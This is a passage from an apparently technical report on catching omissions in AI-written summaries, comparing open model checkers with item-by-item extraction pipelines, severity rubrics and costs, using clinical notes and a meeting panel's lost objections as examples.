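The most natural remedy is to add completeness to the checker's instructions. This raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08. In the single-run pass/fail design, it raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. A second test shows more clearly that the checker had become more likely to flag any text. The texts with physician-labelled errors contained wrong statements but no planted omissions, so asking about completeness should have made little difference to them. Instead, the share of flawed texts flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of error-free texts flagged rose from 52.8% to 72.9%.

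With completeness in the prompt and eight runs, asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered detection from 42.3% to 8.3% and false alarms from 32.1% to 6.5%. Paired discrimination rose by about 0.05, since a score can reflect a slight difference that a pass-or-fail verdict hides.

Running the checker eight times and taking a vote added 0.036 to paired discrimination on average. Voting cancels out errors that vary from run to run, but the checker gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, so there was little variation to cancel.

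Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. Composo's own checker included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it reduced detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% in all three versions. No other rewording improved detection without raising false alarms, so a prompt for an open check should at least ask for omissions explicitly. Even so, the new version missed about three quarters of the flawed notes, and its paired discrimination was only 0.556. Fox and colleagues also wrote a prompt by hand with eight worked examples. It flagged 8.4% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound ones. They count that gap as larger than chance, but the checker is not much use because it missed about eleven omissions in twelve.

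Finally, they used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a model review the errors and propose a new version, and keeps versions that score better. The main search for a better open-check prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on consultations not used in the search, far less than the variation between runs of a single prompt. An earlier, exploratory search had chosen a prompt that flagged 2 of 22 sound notes during development. On the full set, that prompt flagged sound notes almost as often as flawed ones (21.9% versus 23.0%).

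The software could write any prompt, and that exploratory one told the checker to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The checker had no room to do this because the experiment allowed it only a short answer and no reasoning. With more room, the same prompt worked much better, as did other item-by-item methods. Prompt search therefore failed partly because of the experiment's settings, and Fox and colleagues don't claim that every remedy would fail.

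### Why good judgement is not enough

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It studies models that write answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers for marking other work. Its argument includes a proof about what any reviewer of such a list can know. For example, a key for "words that mean big" might contain "large", "huge" and "tiny".

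1. Assume the reviewer has perfect judgement. For any word it names, it knows whether the word belongs on the key.
2. It goes through the key and rejects "tiny". Every wrong entry is written on the key, so it can find all of them this way.
3. Suppose "hefty" belongs on the key but isn't there. The reviewer will discover this only if it thinks of "hefty".
4. Now compare a case in which "hefty" belongs with one in which it doesn't. A reviewer that never thinks of the word makes exactly the same observations in both cases, so it can't tell whether the key is complete.
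5. Testing every word in the language would settle the question. The proof assumes that the reviewer can't test that many, and that nobody has told it how many words the full key should contain.

The conclusion applies to people as much as to models. Chen and colleagues conclude only that a reviewer cannot certify that nothing is missing; a reviewer may still notice a particular gap. A reviewer who knew that the key should have four correct words could tell that one was missing, but would still have to work out which.

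When there is a source, such as the minutes, a checker can go through it sentence by sentence, so the assumption in step 5 no longer holds. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a reliable check for dropped objections. It would apply to a task such as asking whether the panel itself had overlooked a problem.

Giving the checker the minutes doesn't help an open check much, because asking what is missing doesn't make the model go through them. The objections in minutes also aren't labelled. If a member says "I'd be happy to approve this once the other languages are done", the sentence reads like support, and the checker has to recognise that it is a condition. Having the minutes makes it easier to list the objections, but the checker can still miss some. If it finds only four of five, it will see nothing wrong with an output that covers those four.

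Chen and colleagues have some evidence that models are worse at listing the items that fit a rule than at judging items one at a time, even when every item is in view. They showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either listed all the words that fitted or judged each word separately. Four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.48 when listing and 0.60 to 0.77 when judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 and 0.93, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. Every model also showed a gap when the test used numbers instead of words.

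The gap almost disappeared when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reason before answering. GPT-5.1 then scored 0.976 for listing and 0.984 for judging. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reasoning letting a model apply the rule to each word in turn instead of producing the whole list in one pass. This suggests that the open check works poorly mainly because it skips these intermediate steps. It is less clear whether reasoning would help as much with objections, since "contains a double letter" is a much more precise rule than "speaks against the plan".

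### Planted errors in answer keys

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested how models review answers. They took 240 word meanings from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and gave models answer keys to correct. Some keys had two wrong words added, some had two right words removed, and some had no errors.

| Reviewing model | Added wrong words found | Removed right words found | Words wrongly added per sound key |
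|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The 72B model found them only 2.3 times as often, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for every sound key. It found more omissions largely by suggesting more words overall, much as the pass/fail checkers caught more flawed notes by failing more notes overall.

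This first version of the experiment is too pessimistic about checks against a source, because the reviewer had to think of the missing words itself. In another version, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the rule and all 15 candidate words, so the prompt contained everything it needed, as it would for a checker with the minutes. GPT-5.1 found 94.3% of the planted additions and 63.6% of the planted omissions. These rates were far more balanced than in the first version, but it also removed something from 64.0% of the sound keys and added something to 54.4% of them. Subtracting those rates leaves an advantage of 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the figure for omissions was not distinguishable from zero.

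The subtraction is somewhat harsh. GPT-5.1 scored a hit only if it named a word that was actually missing, whereas any addition to a sound key counted as a false alarm. A person who looks up each proposed word benefits when the reviewer names the right one, even if it also proposes others. A program that sends every flagged output back to the writer would benefit much less. One reason to have each flag point to a passage in the source is that a person can then dismiss a bad flag in a few seconds.

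Chen and colleagues also conclude that if each round of review removes wrong entries but rarely restores missing ones, the list becomes more accurate but no more complete. They report signs of this in a school-assessment system they ran, where a model reviewed each draft key adversarially. Wrong entries fell from round to round while omissions rose, and the remaining errors were 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries. This evidence is weak because the automated grader that classified the errors confirmed only a quarter of its own fail verdicts on such items when it ran again. Similarly, several rounds of open review of the panel's output could plausibly correct the claim that the panel supported release but never add that errors more than doubled on long tasks.

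### Human reviewers

Unlike models, people may not find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the asymmetry is specific to machine checkers.

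The comparison is weak because messages to patients differ from clinical notes, and Fox and colleagues did not test any people on their own benchmark. More importantly, the physicians had no source document to check the messages against, so they had to rely on their own sense of what a good message should say. That makes factual errors harder to catch. With the source, their detection of factual errors might have improved more than their detection of omissions, and the same asymmetry could have appeared.

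In the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected, human detection rates ranged from 25% to 92%, varying with the task and with access to the source. None of the studies involved objections, so it is unknown whether a careful person with the minutes would notice the loss of B more often than a model would.

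## Listing the objections in the source

An item-by-item check begins by listing the objections in the source. For the panel, one model call receives the minutes and returns objections A to E. The call should not include the output, because a model that has just read "suggested broader language testing in future" may describe objection A in the same mild terms, and the comparison will then show no difference. The model may also look mainly for objections on topics the output mentions, which would leave out B.

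In the checking pipeline that Fox and colleagues built, the code that writes the extraction prompt has no access to the clinical note. As a further safeguard, a program takes three 120-character samples from each note and halts the run if any of them appears in the prompt. The pipeline stores the finished list so that it can be reused to check several outputs from the same source, such as a first draft and its correction.

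Fox and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical extractor that could see the note, so the case for hiding the note rests on argument alone. One of their results suggests that hiding it isn't essential. When given room to reason, the model using the exploratory prompt from their GEPA search caught more flawed notes than the blind pipeline, even though it listed the facts with the note in view. It also raised more false alarms. The two methods differ in several other ways, so this doesn't show that hiding the note is useless. Doing so takes almost no extra work, and a person can read and correct a separate list before the comparison starts.

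### A record for each objection

Each required item in the clinical lists contains a fact, a supporting quotation of up to 25 words, and a rating of how much a clinician's reading of the note depends on that fact. That is enough for an examination finding, but an objection needs a more detailed record because AI output can mention its topic while leaving out its force, who holds it or its conditions. The proposed record has seven fields: who holds the objection, what it opposes, its ground, its force, any condition or number, whether anyone answered it, and the source quotation. The quotation field comes from Fox and colleagues, but the full set of fields is untested.

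For the panel, five of the fields look like this:

| | Opposes | Ground | Force | Condition or number | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Refusal tests ran only in English | Withholds approval | Tests in other languages first | "will not approve release until" |
| B | Release (implied) | More errors on long tasks | Stated as fact | 4% to 9% | "from 4% to 9%" |
| C | The claim of "no serious problems" | Too little adversarial testing | "cannot support" | Three days | "cannot support 'no serious problems'" |
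| D | The benefit estimate | Not stated | "probably" | None | "probably too high" |
| E | The charts | Colours are hard to read | Plain complaint | None | "hard to read" |

The other two fields are nearly empty because the minutes attribute only A to a member and record no reply to any of the five objections. The extractor should enter "not stated" where information is missing instead of guessing.

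The field for each objection's force should stay close to the source's wording, because a rating such as "strong" is already a summary and could soften the objection before the comparison begins. The field for replies should show whether a reply resolved the objection or only answered it. If a manager replied to objection A by promising language tests next year and the member did not accept that, the objection is still open. If the member withdrew the objection, an output may fairly leave it out.

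### How finely to split

Fox and colleagues allow only one fact per item. When they tried to delete facts from notes to build their benchmark, compound items were the biggest single cause they identified for failures to remove a fact completely. One such item covered a patient's whole surgical and medical history, and it was unclear which passages of the note stated it. In a list of objections, "Members had concerns about testing" would cause the same trouble, since an output that mentions any one concern would partly match it.

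Elaraby and Litman split each argument further into atomic facts and discard any fact that doesn't follow from the argument. This can separate an objection from its consequence. Objection A would become "refusal tests covered only English" and "one member has not approved release". If an output included both statements but left out the condition linking them, a checker would still mark both as present. It seems better to keep each objection, by one holder against one target, as a single record whose fields the checker can compare separately.

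Another option is to use the source's sentences unchanged, as Lin and colleagues do in their detector for hospital summaries. A program splits the text the same way every time and preserves the wording, whereas a model that rewrites the text as facts can drop or alter details. Sentences are a poor unit for meetings, because people often spread an objection over several sentences or put two objections into one. The quotation field keeps some of the benefit of preserving the wording, since anyone can compare the record with the original words.

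### How long a list to make

Fox and colleagues tested methods that used lists of different lengths and checked every item against the note. On the full benchmark, the best open check scored 0.634 for paired discrimination on omissions.

| Items per consultation | Full benchmark | Subset of 151 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 | 0.647 | Not reported |
| About 39, before an audit | Not reported | 0.786 |
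| About 38, after an audit | 0.795 | 0.762 |
| About 62, with no audit | 0.817 | 0.801 |

The shortest list barely improved on an open check, and going from about 39 items to 62 added little. The jump in performance between 25 and 39 items can't be attributed to length alone, because the methods also used different prompts and answer formats.

The usual rule for the longest list flags any note that misses an item, and it flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Many items on the list were things that no real note would include.

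A list of objections should not aim for these lengths, because a consultation establishes dozens of facts, while a meeting may produce three objections or thirty. A model asked for "the five main objections" will probably return five either way. Fox and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by giving no target number to the model that separated core facts from background ones. An extractor for minutes should likewise list every candidate objection, even a minor one about chart colours. The severity grades can then be used to pick out the ones that deserve attention.

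### Auditing the list

An audit looks for items that the source doesn't support and items that repeat each other. A program can do part of this by searching the source for each quotation. If the words aren't there, the record is wrong or the model has paraphrased. A match shows only that the words appear in the source, so a model or a person still has to judge whether they are an objection.

The lists behind the clinical benchmark went through a stricter audit. A list with any material fault got one revision, and the researchers discarded it if faults remained. They initially discarded 19 of the 57 lists made from recordings of clinicians talking to actors. The extractor had stated garbled speech as fact, padded the lists with small talk, and bundled correct statements with errors.

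A new prompt reduced the number to 13, and removing a header from the transcripts reduced it to 11. The header came from the card that told the actor what to complain about, so it described the script and not necessarily the consultation. Minutes have similar attachments, such as an agenda or a draft resolution, and the extractor shouldn't treat those as things the panel said. The last reduction, to 4, came mainly from deleting disputed entries in a separate list of errors that a note must not contain, so the final figure makes the extraction of required facts look somewhat more reliable than it was. A checker in real use also can't discard a difficult meeting, so it would have to pass a failed list to a person.

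Fox and colleagues' checking pipeline includes a lighter audit, which cut the average list only from 39.2 to 37.6 items. The audit also assigned the severity grades and accounted for 71% of the pipeline's cost of $0.45 per note. For a short list of objections, a quotation search and a single grading call might do the same work and cost less, although Fox and colleagues did not test that combination.

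Audits can also drop objections. The clinical audits remove trivia, and a model applying that instruction to minutes might remove a lone dissent as unrepresentative. It is safer to let the audit delete only unsupported items and true duplicates. Merging duplicates also needs care. If one member makes approval conditional on language tests and another says the tests would be nice to have, the merged record should name both people and keep the condition. Otherwise, merging them would soften objection A.

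### Long sources and implied objections

A model that reads a long source in one pass may miss objections in the middle, although the evidence for this kind of omission comes from summaries of court opinions, not extraction. Lin and colleagues used a more thorough procedure for the model judge they compared with their detector. The hospital records averaged about 580 sentences, and the judge rated up to 20 consecutive sentences per call, with the first 40,000 characters of the record included each time as background.

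The same procedure would suit a long transcript, with the question changed to whether each sentence counts against a claim or plan. The model would judge every sentence instead of listing the objections in one go, and Chen and colleagues found models more accurate at judging than at listing. Overlapping the batches would reduce the risk of cutting an objection in half.

The parts of an objection can be too far apart to fit in one batch. A member might point out early in the meeting that the refusal tests were only in English, and say an hour later, "My approval depends on the point I made earlier." Neither passage contains all of objection A. After the batches are processed, another call should read all the records together and join those with the same holder and target, keeping every quotation. It should also look for later replies and withdrawals.

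Implied objections require more judgement. Nobody in the minutes says that the rise in errors counts against release, so a strict extractor could skip B as a statistic, while a loose one could treat every unfavourable number as dissent. The revised clinical prompt tells the extractor not to turn an unclear or contradicted statement into a confident fact, and it allows only clean evidence to support required facts. The first rule works well here too. For "I suppose we can live with the error rate", the record should quote the words and mark the reading as uncertain. The second rule would exclude such statements, which makes more sense for an answer key, where a doubtful item spoils the measurement, than for a checker, where a person can quickly dismiss it.

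### Grading severity

Models disagree about which losses matter unless they have a written standard. Fox and colleagues had two successive models from one family grade the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models agreed on 66% of them, but two graders who both use one grade most of the time will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models had an observed agreement of 66% and a kappa of 0.177, which implies a chance agreement of about 58.7%. Most of the disagreement ran in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

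With a written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. Comparing this with the result before the rubric overstates the rubric's effect, because the models and the details had also changed. On the original, harder set-up, which matched details across separate lists, agreement using the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

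The rubric applies four tests in order. Adapted to the panel, they work like this:

1. Would the person deciding plausibly act differently if the output lost the objection? If so, it is critical, as A, B and C are.
2. Even if the decision stayed the same, would the loss remove a safeguard or hide a risk? That would also make it critical. D and E don't meet this test.
3. Would the loss materially weaken the record? D is supporting, because a later reader would want to know that someone doubted the benefit estimate.
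4. Anything left is peripheral, which is where E belongs.

D's grade is open to dispute. If the panel favoured release mainly because of the expected benefit, an inflated estimate could change the decision, which would make D critical. Under the rubric, graders who are torn between two grades choose the lower one, so that the benchmark doesn't exaggerate severity. A checker for objections has more reason to choose the higher one, because a grade that is too low may hide a serious loss, while one that is too high wastes a few seconds of someone's time.

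Graders should also ignore tone. Under the clinical rubric, they judge an error by its consequences, regardless of how dramatic the topic is. The same approach suits meetings, where a politely worded condition can matter more than an angry complaint.

Models can agree on a grade and still be wrong. The rubric made both models more severe, and one of them graded 64% of 472 details as critical with it and 51% without it. An independent clinician applied the rubric to 12 findings from the companion audit of scribe products, matching the existing grade on 9 and differing by one grade on the other 3. The results were less favourable for ten facts that the checking pipeline had graded as critical and reported missing. A physician author, grading blind, called only one of them critical, and six after seeing the context, but considered all ten clinically material. Nobody has measured how well models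 agree on the severity of objections.

### Other ways to decide what matters

An older method ties importance to the decision the reader has to make. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list facts from a conversation between a patient and a clinician, separately from the summary under test. The model also produced up to ten possible diagnoses, then graded each fact as critical, important or other, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. For one tired patient, low haemoglobin received a weight of 1 and a trip to Vermont received 0.1, though the trip could have been critical if anyone had suspected Lyme disease.

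Each fact also gets a second weight, which is highest when no other fact can substitute for it. The model groups the facts for or against each diagnosis by the bodily process they indicate, and each fact in a group of n gets a weight of 1/n. If pain and swelling are the only two facts that indicate inflammation, each gets 1/2, and a fact alone in its group gets 1. A fact's final weight is the larger of its two kinds of weight, and the summary's score is the sum of the final weights of the facts it omits.

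Applying this to the panel, with the release decision in place of a diagnosis, would give D a different weight from the rubric's. D is the only objection to the benefit estimate, so its weight would be 1, even though its importance alone is worth 0.5. That is partly reasonable, because without D the reader has no sign that anyone disputes the estimate. However, any lone objection would get the maximum weight if it had even a trivial bearing on the decision.

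The method also counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, such as "severe" from "severe pain". It would therefore count A and C as omitted along with B and E, and the panel output would score 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. This rule catches softening but can't distinguish it from a complete loss. Schumacher and colleagues report broad agreement with three doctors who reviewed a sample of 330 clinical facts. The doctors judged the facts' effect on a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence about dissent in a meeting.

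OmitEHR, the detector from Lin and colleagues, was trained on 5,000 hospital admissions for which clinicians had written summaries, so it needs no written standard of importance. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the records according to whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model was trained to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record, another model checks whether the top 100 are reflected in the AI-written summary, and the system reports any that are missing.

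OmitEHR's method worked better than asking a model directly what was important. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each method for 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the omissions from OmitEHR, compared with 33.2% when GPT-5-mini rated importance. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% and 6.8%, respectively, so they disagreed on more than a quarter of the omissions from each method. The review measured only whether the reported omissions were real, not how many others the system had missed.

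The risk mentioned earlier, that such a detector learns to ignore dissent, would be hard to notice. Suppose one member withheld approval at each of an organisation's 100 meetings, and the minutes recorded this for only 20 of them. A model trained on those minutes would learn that such a statement belongs in a summary about a fifth of the time. It would rank the statement below routine decisions and action points, and the system would never check for anything below the cut-off. Testing on other minutes from the same organisation would not expose the problem, because the test labels would also omit most dissent and the detector would appear accurate when it left dissent out.

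Lin and colleagues did not test objections, so this is an inference from how the training works. They acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. They also chose summaries from before language models were widely used, and an organisation whose recent minutes were written by AI might be unable to do the same. A learned ranking could still help with the rest of a long source, provided every objection bypasses the cut-off.

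### Why old summaries are a poor answer key

Clinicians' notes are incomplete, even though medicine has strong incentives to keep good records. When Fox and colleagues audited reference notes, they counted 1,030 discrepancies in the 53 notes from one collection. Of these, 574 were missing facts and 345 were critical. The totals are probably too high, partly because the notes in that collection were brief by design. But if summaries were graded against such notes, a summary would be marked wrong for including a fact the clinician forgot and right for leaving it out.

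The same caution applies to lists that people write for a test. The researchers had scripted 30 consultations themselves and already had lists of the facts each note should contain. Blind extraction found 13 more core facts, across 7 consultations, that were missing from those lists. Most were negative findings or advice about when to seek help, which are perhaps the closest clinical equivalent of a caveat.

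### How complete the list is likely to be

Blind extraction recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the authors had listed (99.4%), and 93.8% in the worst consultation. This is strong evidence that a model can list explicit facts from a short, clean text.

The figure excludes 3 of the 30 consultations because their extracted lists failed the audit. The extracted lists were also much longer than the authors' lists, with 42.4 required facts per consultation compared with 24.1, which made it easier to cover everything on the authors' lists. The conversations were scripted, so they had none of the garbled speech that caused so much trouble in the recordings.

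Objections are probably harder to extract than clinical facts, because the model has to recognise a statement's purpose as well as its content. The work on legal opinions doesn't show how much harder, because people had already marked the arguments before a model split them up.

The checker can catch a lost objection only if it is on the list. If the extractor lists 90% of the objections that an output has lost, and the later comparison catches 80% of those, the checker catches 72% overall. Even a perfect comparison would catch only 90%. No audit can certify that the list is complete, for the reason given in the proof about answer keys, and an auditor who asks what the list has left out is doing an open check again.

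The list of objections can still be made more complete. Two models could extract objections separately and pool their records, which would help to the extent that they miss different objections. People who attended the meeting could also read the list. The member who raised objection A would need only a few seconds to notice that it was missing.

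## Looking up each objection in the output

Once the list exists, the checker answers a closed question about each objection: is it present, partly present or absent in the output? In an open check, the model has to work out what to look for. Here the list supplies that, so the model only has to find a particular statement in a short text.

For every "present" or "partly present", the checker should also copy out the words of the output that support its verdict. A program can then search the output for the quotation and reject the verdict if the words aren't there. For the panel, the result should look like this:

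| | Verdict | Quotation from the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Partly present | "suggested broader language testing in future" |
| B | Absent | None |
| C | Partly present | "noted that adversarial testing was brief" |
| D | Present | "thought the benefit estimate probably too high" |
| E | Absent | None |

The quotation makes it harder for the checker to mark an objection as present when the output doesn't contain it, and anyone can compare the quotation with the minutes to see what happened to A. It doesn't help when the checker misses a passage and wrongly returns "absent", because that verdict comes with no quotation. A second call that searches again for each item marked absent can catch some of these mistakes.

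Closed questions still require judgement, mostly about when the middle answer applies. In OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues used three labels to compare a sentence from a hospital record with a summary. A sentence is "directly included" if the summary states the same fact, even in different words. It is "indirectly related" if it supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. Otherwise it is "not related".

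Two clinicians labelled the same 300 sentences and agreed on 81% of them. Of their 57 disagreements, 33 were over whether a sentence was indirectly related or not related. GPT-5-mini agreed with one clinician on 71% of the sentences and with the other on 69%. On 58 sentences, the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model. A third annotator, working blind, sided with the model on 26 of those. Many of the disputed sentences were probably borderline, so a better model might not settle them.

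OmitEHR reports a sentence as omitted only if it is "not related" to the summary. Applied to the panel, that rule would probably miss A and C, because the output mentions language testing and how short the adversarial tests were.

### How the clinical pipeline performed

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of their item-by-item pipeline. In the shorter version, a model lists the facts in the transcript and a checker marks each one as present or absent in the note. The longer version adds the audit and the severity grades, allows a partial verdict, and rechecks every fact marked absent. On 151 pairs not used in any prompt search, the shorter version averaged a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions. Its three runs ranged from 0.771 to 0.801, while three runs of the best open check on the same pairs ranged from 0.531 to 0.649.

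The benchmark may overstate how well the pipeline works. To make the flawed notes, the researchers deleted facts that a model had extracted from the transcripts, and the pipeline uses the same model to extract its facts. Its list is therefore likely to include whatever they deleted. Their best evidence against this concern is that a deliberately crude item-by-item method, with different prompts and a different extracting model, scored 0.801 on the same pairs.

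They also gave a physician ten notes on which the longer pipeline and the best open check disagreed. Without knowing which checker had reached which conclusion, the physician agreed with the pipeline all ten times. In six of these notes, the pipeline had identified the deleted fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while the open check had passed the note. Ten cases are few, and the physician is one of the paper's authors, so the crude method provides stronger evidence, though it too depends on how a model identifies facts. A test on objections would be more convincing if people chose which ones to remove.

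### Why averaging the verdicts fails

Flagging any output whose coverage falls below a cut-off works badly for a single omission. Coverage is the share of items that the output contains, so it combines the verdicts into one number, which barely changes when one item is missing from a long list. If a note contains all 38 facts on a list, its coverage is 1. If one fact is missing, its coverage is 37/38, or 0.974, which is only 2.6 percentage points lower.

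Sound notes vary by more than that. In the clinical benchmark they averaged 0.953, equivalent to missing nearly two of the 38 facts, because a good note can leave out minor facts. Notes with a planted omission averaged 0.929. A sound note that leaves out two trivial facts scores 36/38, or 0.947, while a note that omits only a drug allergy scores 37/38, or 0.974. Any cut-off that flags the note with the missing allergy therefore also flags the sound one.

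Fox and colleagues therefore stopped averaging the checker's verdicts and instead flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. On the 151 pairs, with false alarms at 2.1%, averaging caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission and the new rule caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts.

The researchers devised the rule after seeing these verdicts, so its success on the same pairs is weak evidence. But it also caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions outside the original subset. On the full benchmark, it caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of sound ones. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 3 flagged notes out of 112, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.6%.

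The rule still missed about three quarters of the omissions. Some of these involved lesser facts, which it ignores by design, but it caught only 39.7% of the critical omissions. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because sound notes often leave those facts out.

Missing one item lowers the average much more on a list of five objections than on a list of 38 facts, but averaging still counts every objection equally. An output that drops only objection B has a coverage of 4/5, the same as one that drops only the complaint about chart colours. The rule correctly treats these two outputs differently.

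The rule flags the panel's actual output because B is critical and absent. E is also absent but doesn't trigger the rule because it is peripheral. A and C don't trigger it because they are only partly present. If the writer then added the error rates and changed nothing else, the output would pass even though it still reduces a blocking condition to a suggestion. Partly present objections therefore need their own rule.

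### The same steps in one call

The other method that worked is the single prompt from the exploratory search, which has the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues reran it with the same wording, a high reasoning setting and up to 12,000 tokens for the answer. They call this version the evolved prompt.

The model returns a score from 0 to 10. It gave exactly 10 to more than 90% of the sound notes, so the researchers treated any lower score as a flag. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority decision. This caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of those with a critical omission, and it flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

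That cut-off depends on how the model scores sound notes. Most of the flawed notes it caught had scored 9, so a slightly stricter rule that did not flag 9s caught only 14.3%, with false alarms at 0.9%. Anyone using the prompt on different material has to set the cut-off again using outputs known to be sound. The original cut-off failed when the researchers applied it to real notes.

For the panel, the second model would use the evolved prompt to read the minutes and the output together, list the objections itself and return a single number, perhaps 6. That score would rightly flag the output, but the manager would learn only that something may be wrong and would have to reread the minutes to find out what. An output that dropped only the chart colours might score 9 and also be flagged.

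### Cost and the content of a flag

The table compares four of the methods on price, performance and what a flag contains. The hand-written prompt is the open check with eight worked examples. It also lists any critical omissions it notices, and a flag here means that this list isn't empty.

| Method | Cost per note | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
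| Hand-written open prompt | $0.005 | 9.6% | 0.9% | A description of the missing fact |
| Evolved prompt | $0.046 | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |
| Shorter pipeline | $0.094 | 16.0% | 8.5% | A coverage score |
| Longer pipeline with the rule | $0.45 | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the source |

The shorter pipeline's detection and false-alarm rates come from the 151-pair subset, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other rates. The pipeline has no severity grades and can't use the rule, which is why it performs poorly here despite its high paired discrimination.

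Fox and colleagues give the cost of the evolved prompt for one call, but its detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs. Single runs had slightly higher detection rates, between 38.6% and 41.0%, with false alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%. The longer pipeline costs less per note when several notes share a source, because it can reuse its list. Its average cost fell to $0.14 on the benchmark, where each consultation had several versions of its note. Lin and colleagues report that OmitEHR costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the model that does the comparison. Its detection rate is unknown, so it can't be ranked against the methods in the table.

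At these rates, if 20 of 100 outputs had an omission, the longer pipeline would raise about 5 correct flags and 2 wrong ones, and miss 15 of the flawed outputs. The evolved prompt would raise about 7 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, and miss 13. The hand-written prompt would raise about 2 correct flags and 1 wrong one. Its flags would be right about as often as the pipeline's, but it would miss 18 of the flawed outputs.

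The two methods partly catch different omissions. The benchmark's flawed notes come from 112 consultations. In 25 of them, the evolved prompt flagged an omission and the pipeline flagged none, while the reverse was true in 7. Running both would catch more omissions but also raise more false alarms.

The pipeline's flags about objections seem worth the higher price whenever a person has to act on them. A person can confirm a flag such as "The output does not mention that errors rose from 4% to 9% on long tasks" in seconds, and a program can pass the same sentence back to the writer as an instruction. The writer can't tell from a score of 6 what to correct. At 45 cents per output, cost would matter for a clinic with thousands of notes a week, but hardly for a panel that meets once a month.

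### Which ingredient does the work

Unlike an open check, an item-by-item check has a list, requires a separate verdict on each item, and usually uses more computation. To separate the effects of these differences, Fox and colleagues added them to an open check that gives one score per note. All the figures below come from the 151-pair subset.

| Set-up | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
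| Open check, one score | 0.570 |
| Same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| Same, with a reasoning budget and no list | 0.670 |
| Same, with both | 0.699 |
| Shorter pipeline: a closed verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

Giving the open check the list produced 0.064 of the total 0.216 improvement, or about 30%, which leaves about 70% for the closed verdicts. This split is approximate because the open check's score with the list, 0.634, comes from a single run, while three runs without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The list in the prompt was also the audited one, which was slightly shorter than the list the pipeline used.

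Reasoning alone accounted for 0.100 of the improvement, which is nearly half and more than the list contributed. Even with both the list and the reasoning budget, the open check scored 0.087 below the pipeline and cost about three times as much per note as the pipeline's checking stage. Spending more on an open question therefore helps, but closed questions work better and are cheaper once the list exists.

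The likely reason is that a single score loses most of what the model has found. Even when given the list of facts, the open check used only four different scores across the 198 notes in the subset. A model that finds one of 38 facts missing still has to choose between a 9 and an 8, and it usually gives the note the same score as a sound one. With a separate verdict on each fact, the model doesn't have to fit the omission into an overall score.

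Dividing the task into general criteria doesn't have the same effect. G-Eval, a widely used method, scores a text on several named qualities, using an open question for each, but its paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.568 on the full benchmark. A checker for objections therefore needs specific questions, such as "does the output state that errors rose on long tasks?", rather than separate scores for "completeness" and "balance".

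With the same reasoning budget, the evolved prompt reached 0.669 and the plain open check reached 0.670, so the instruction to list the facts first added nothing to paired discrimination. The evolved prompt's advantage is that it gives sound notes a perfect score, which makes a simple cut-off possible. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would do the same with that reasoning budget, so the listing instruction may deserve less credit than they give it.

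The wording of the closed question seems to matter less. The researchers also ran their prompt search on the shorter pipeline's lookup instruction, which grew from 564 characters to 3,183. It gained sensible advice, such as that a mention of the same topic is not enough and that a possible diagnosis differs from a confirmed one. On the reserved pairs, discrimination went from 0.801 to 0.779, a difference well within chance. However, the researchers created the omissions in these pairs by deleting text, so advice about certainty had little opportunity to help. It could help more with objections, which writers often reword.

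### Objections that survive somewhere else

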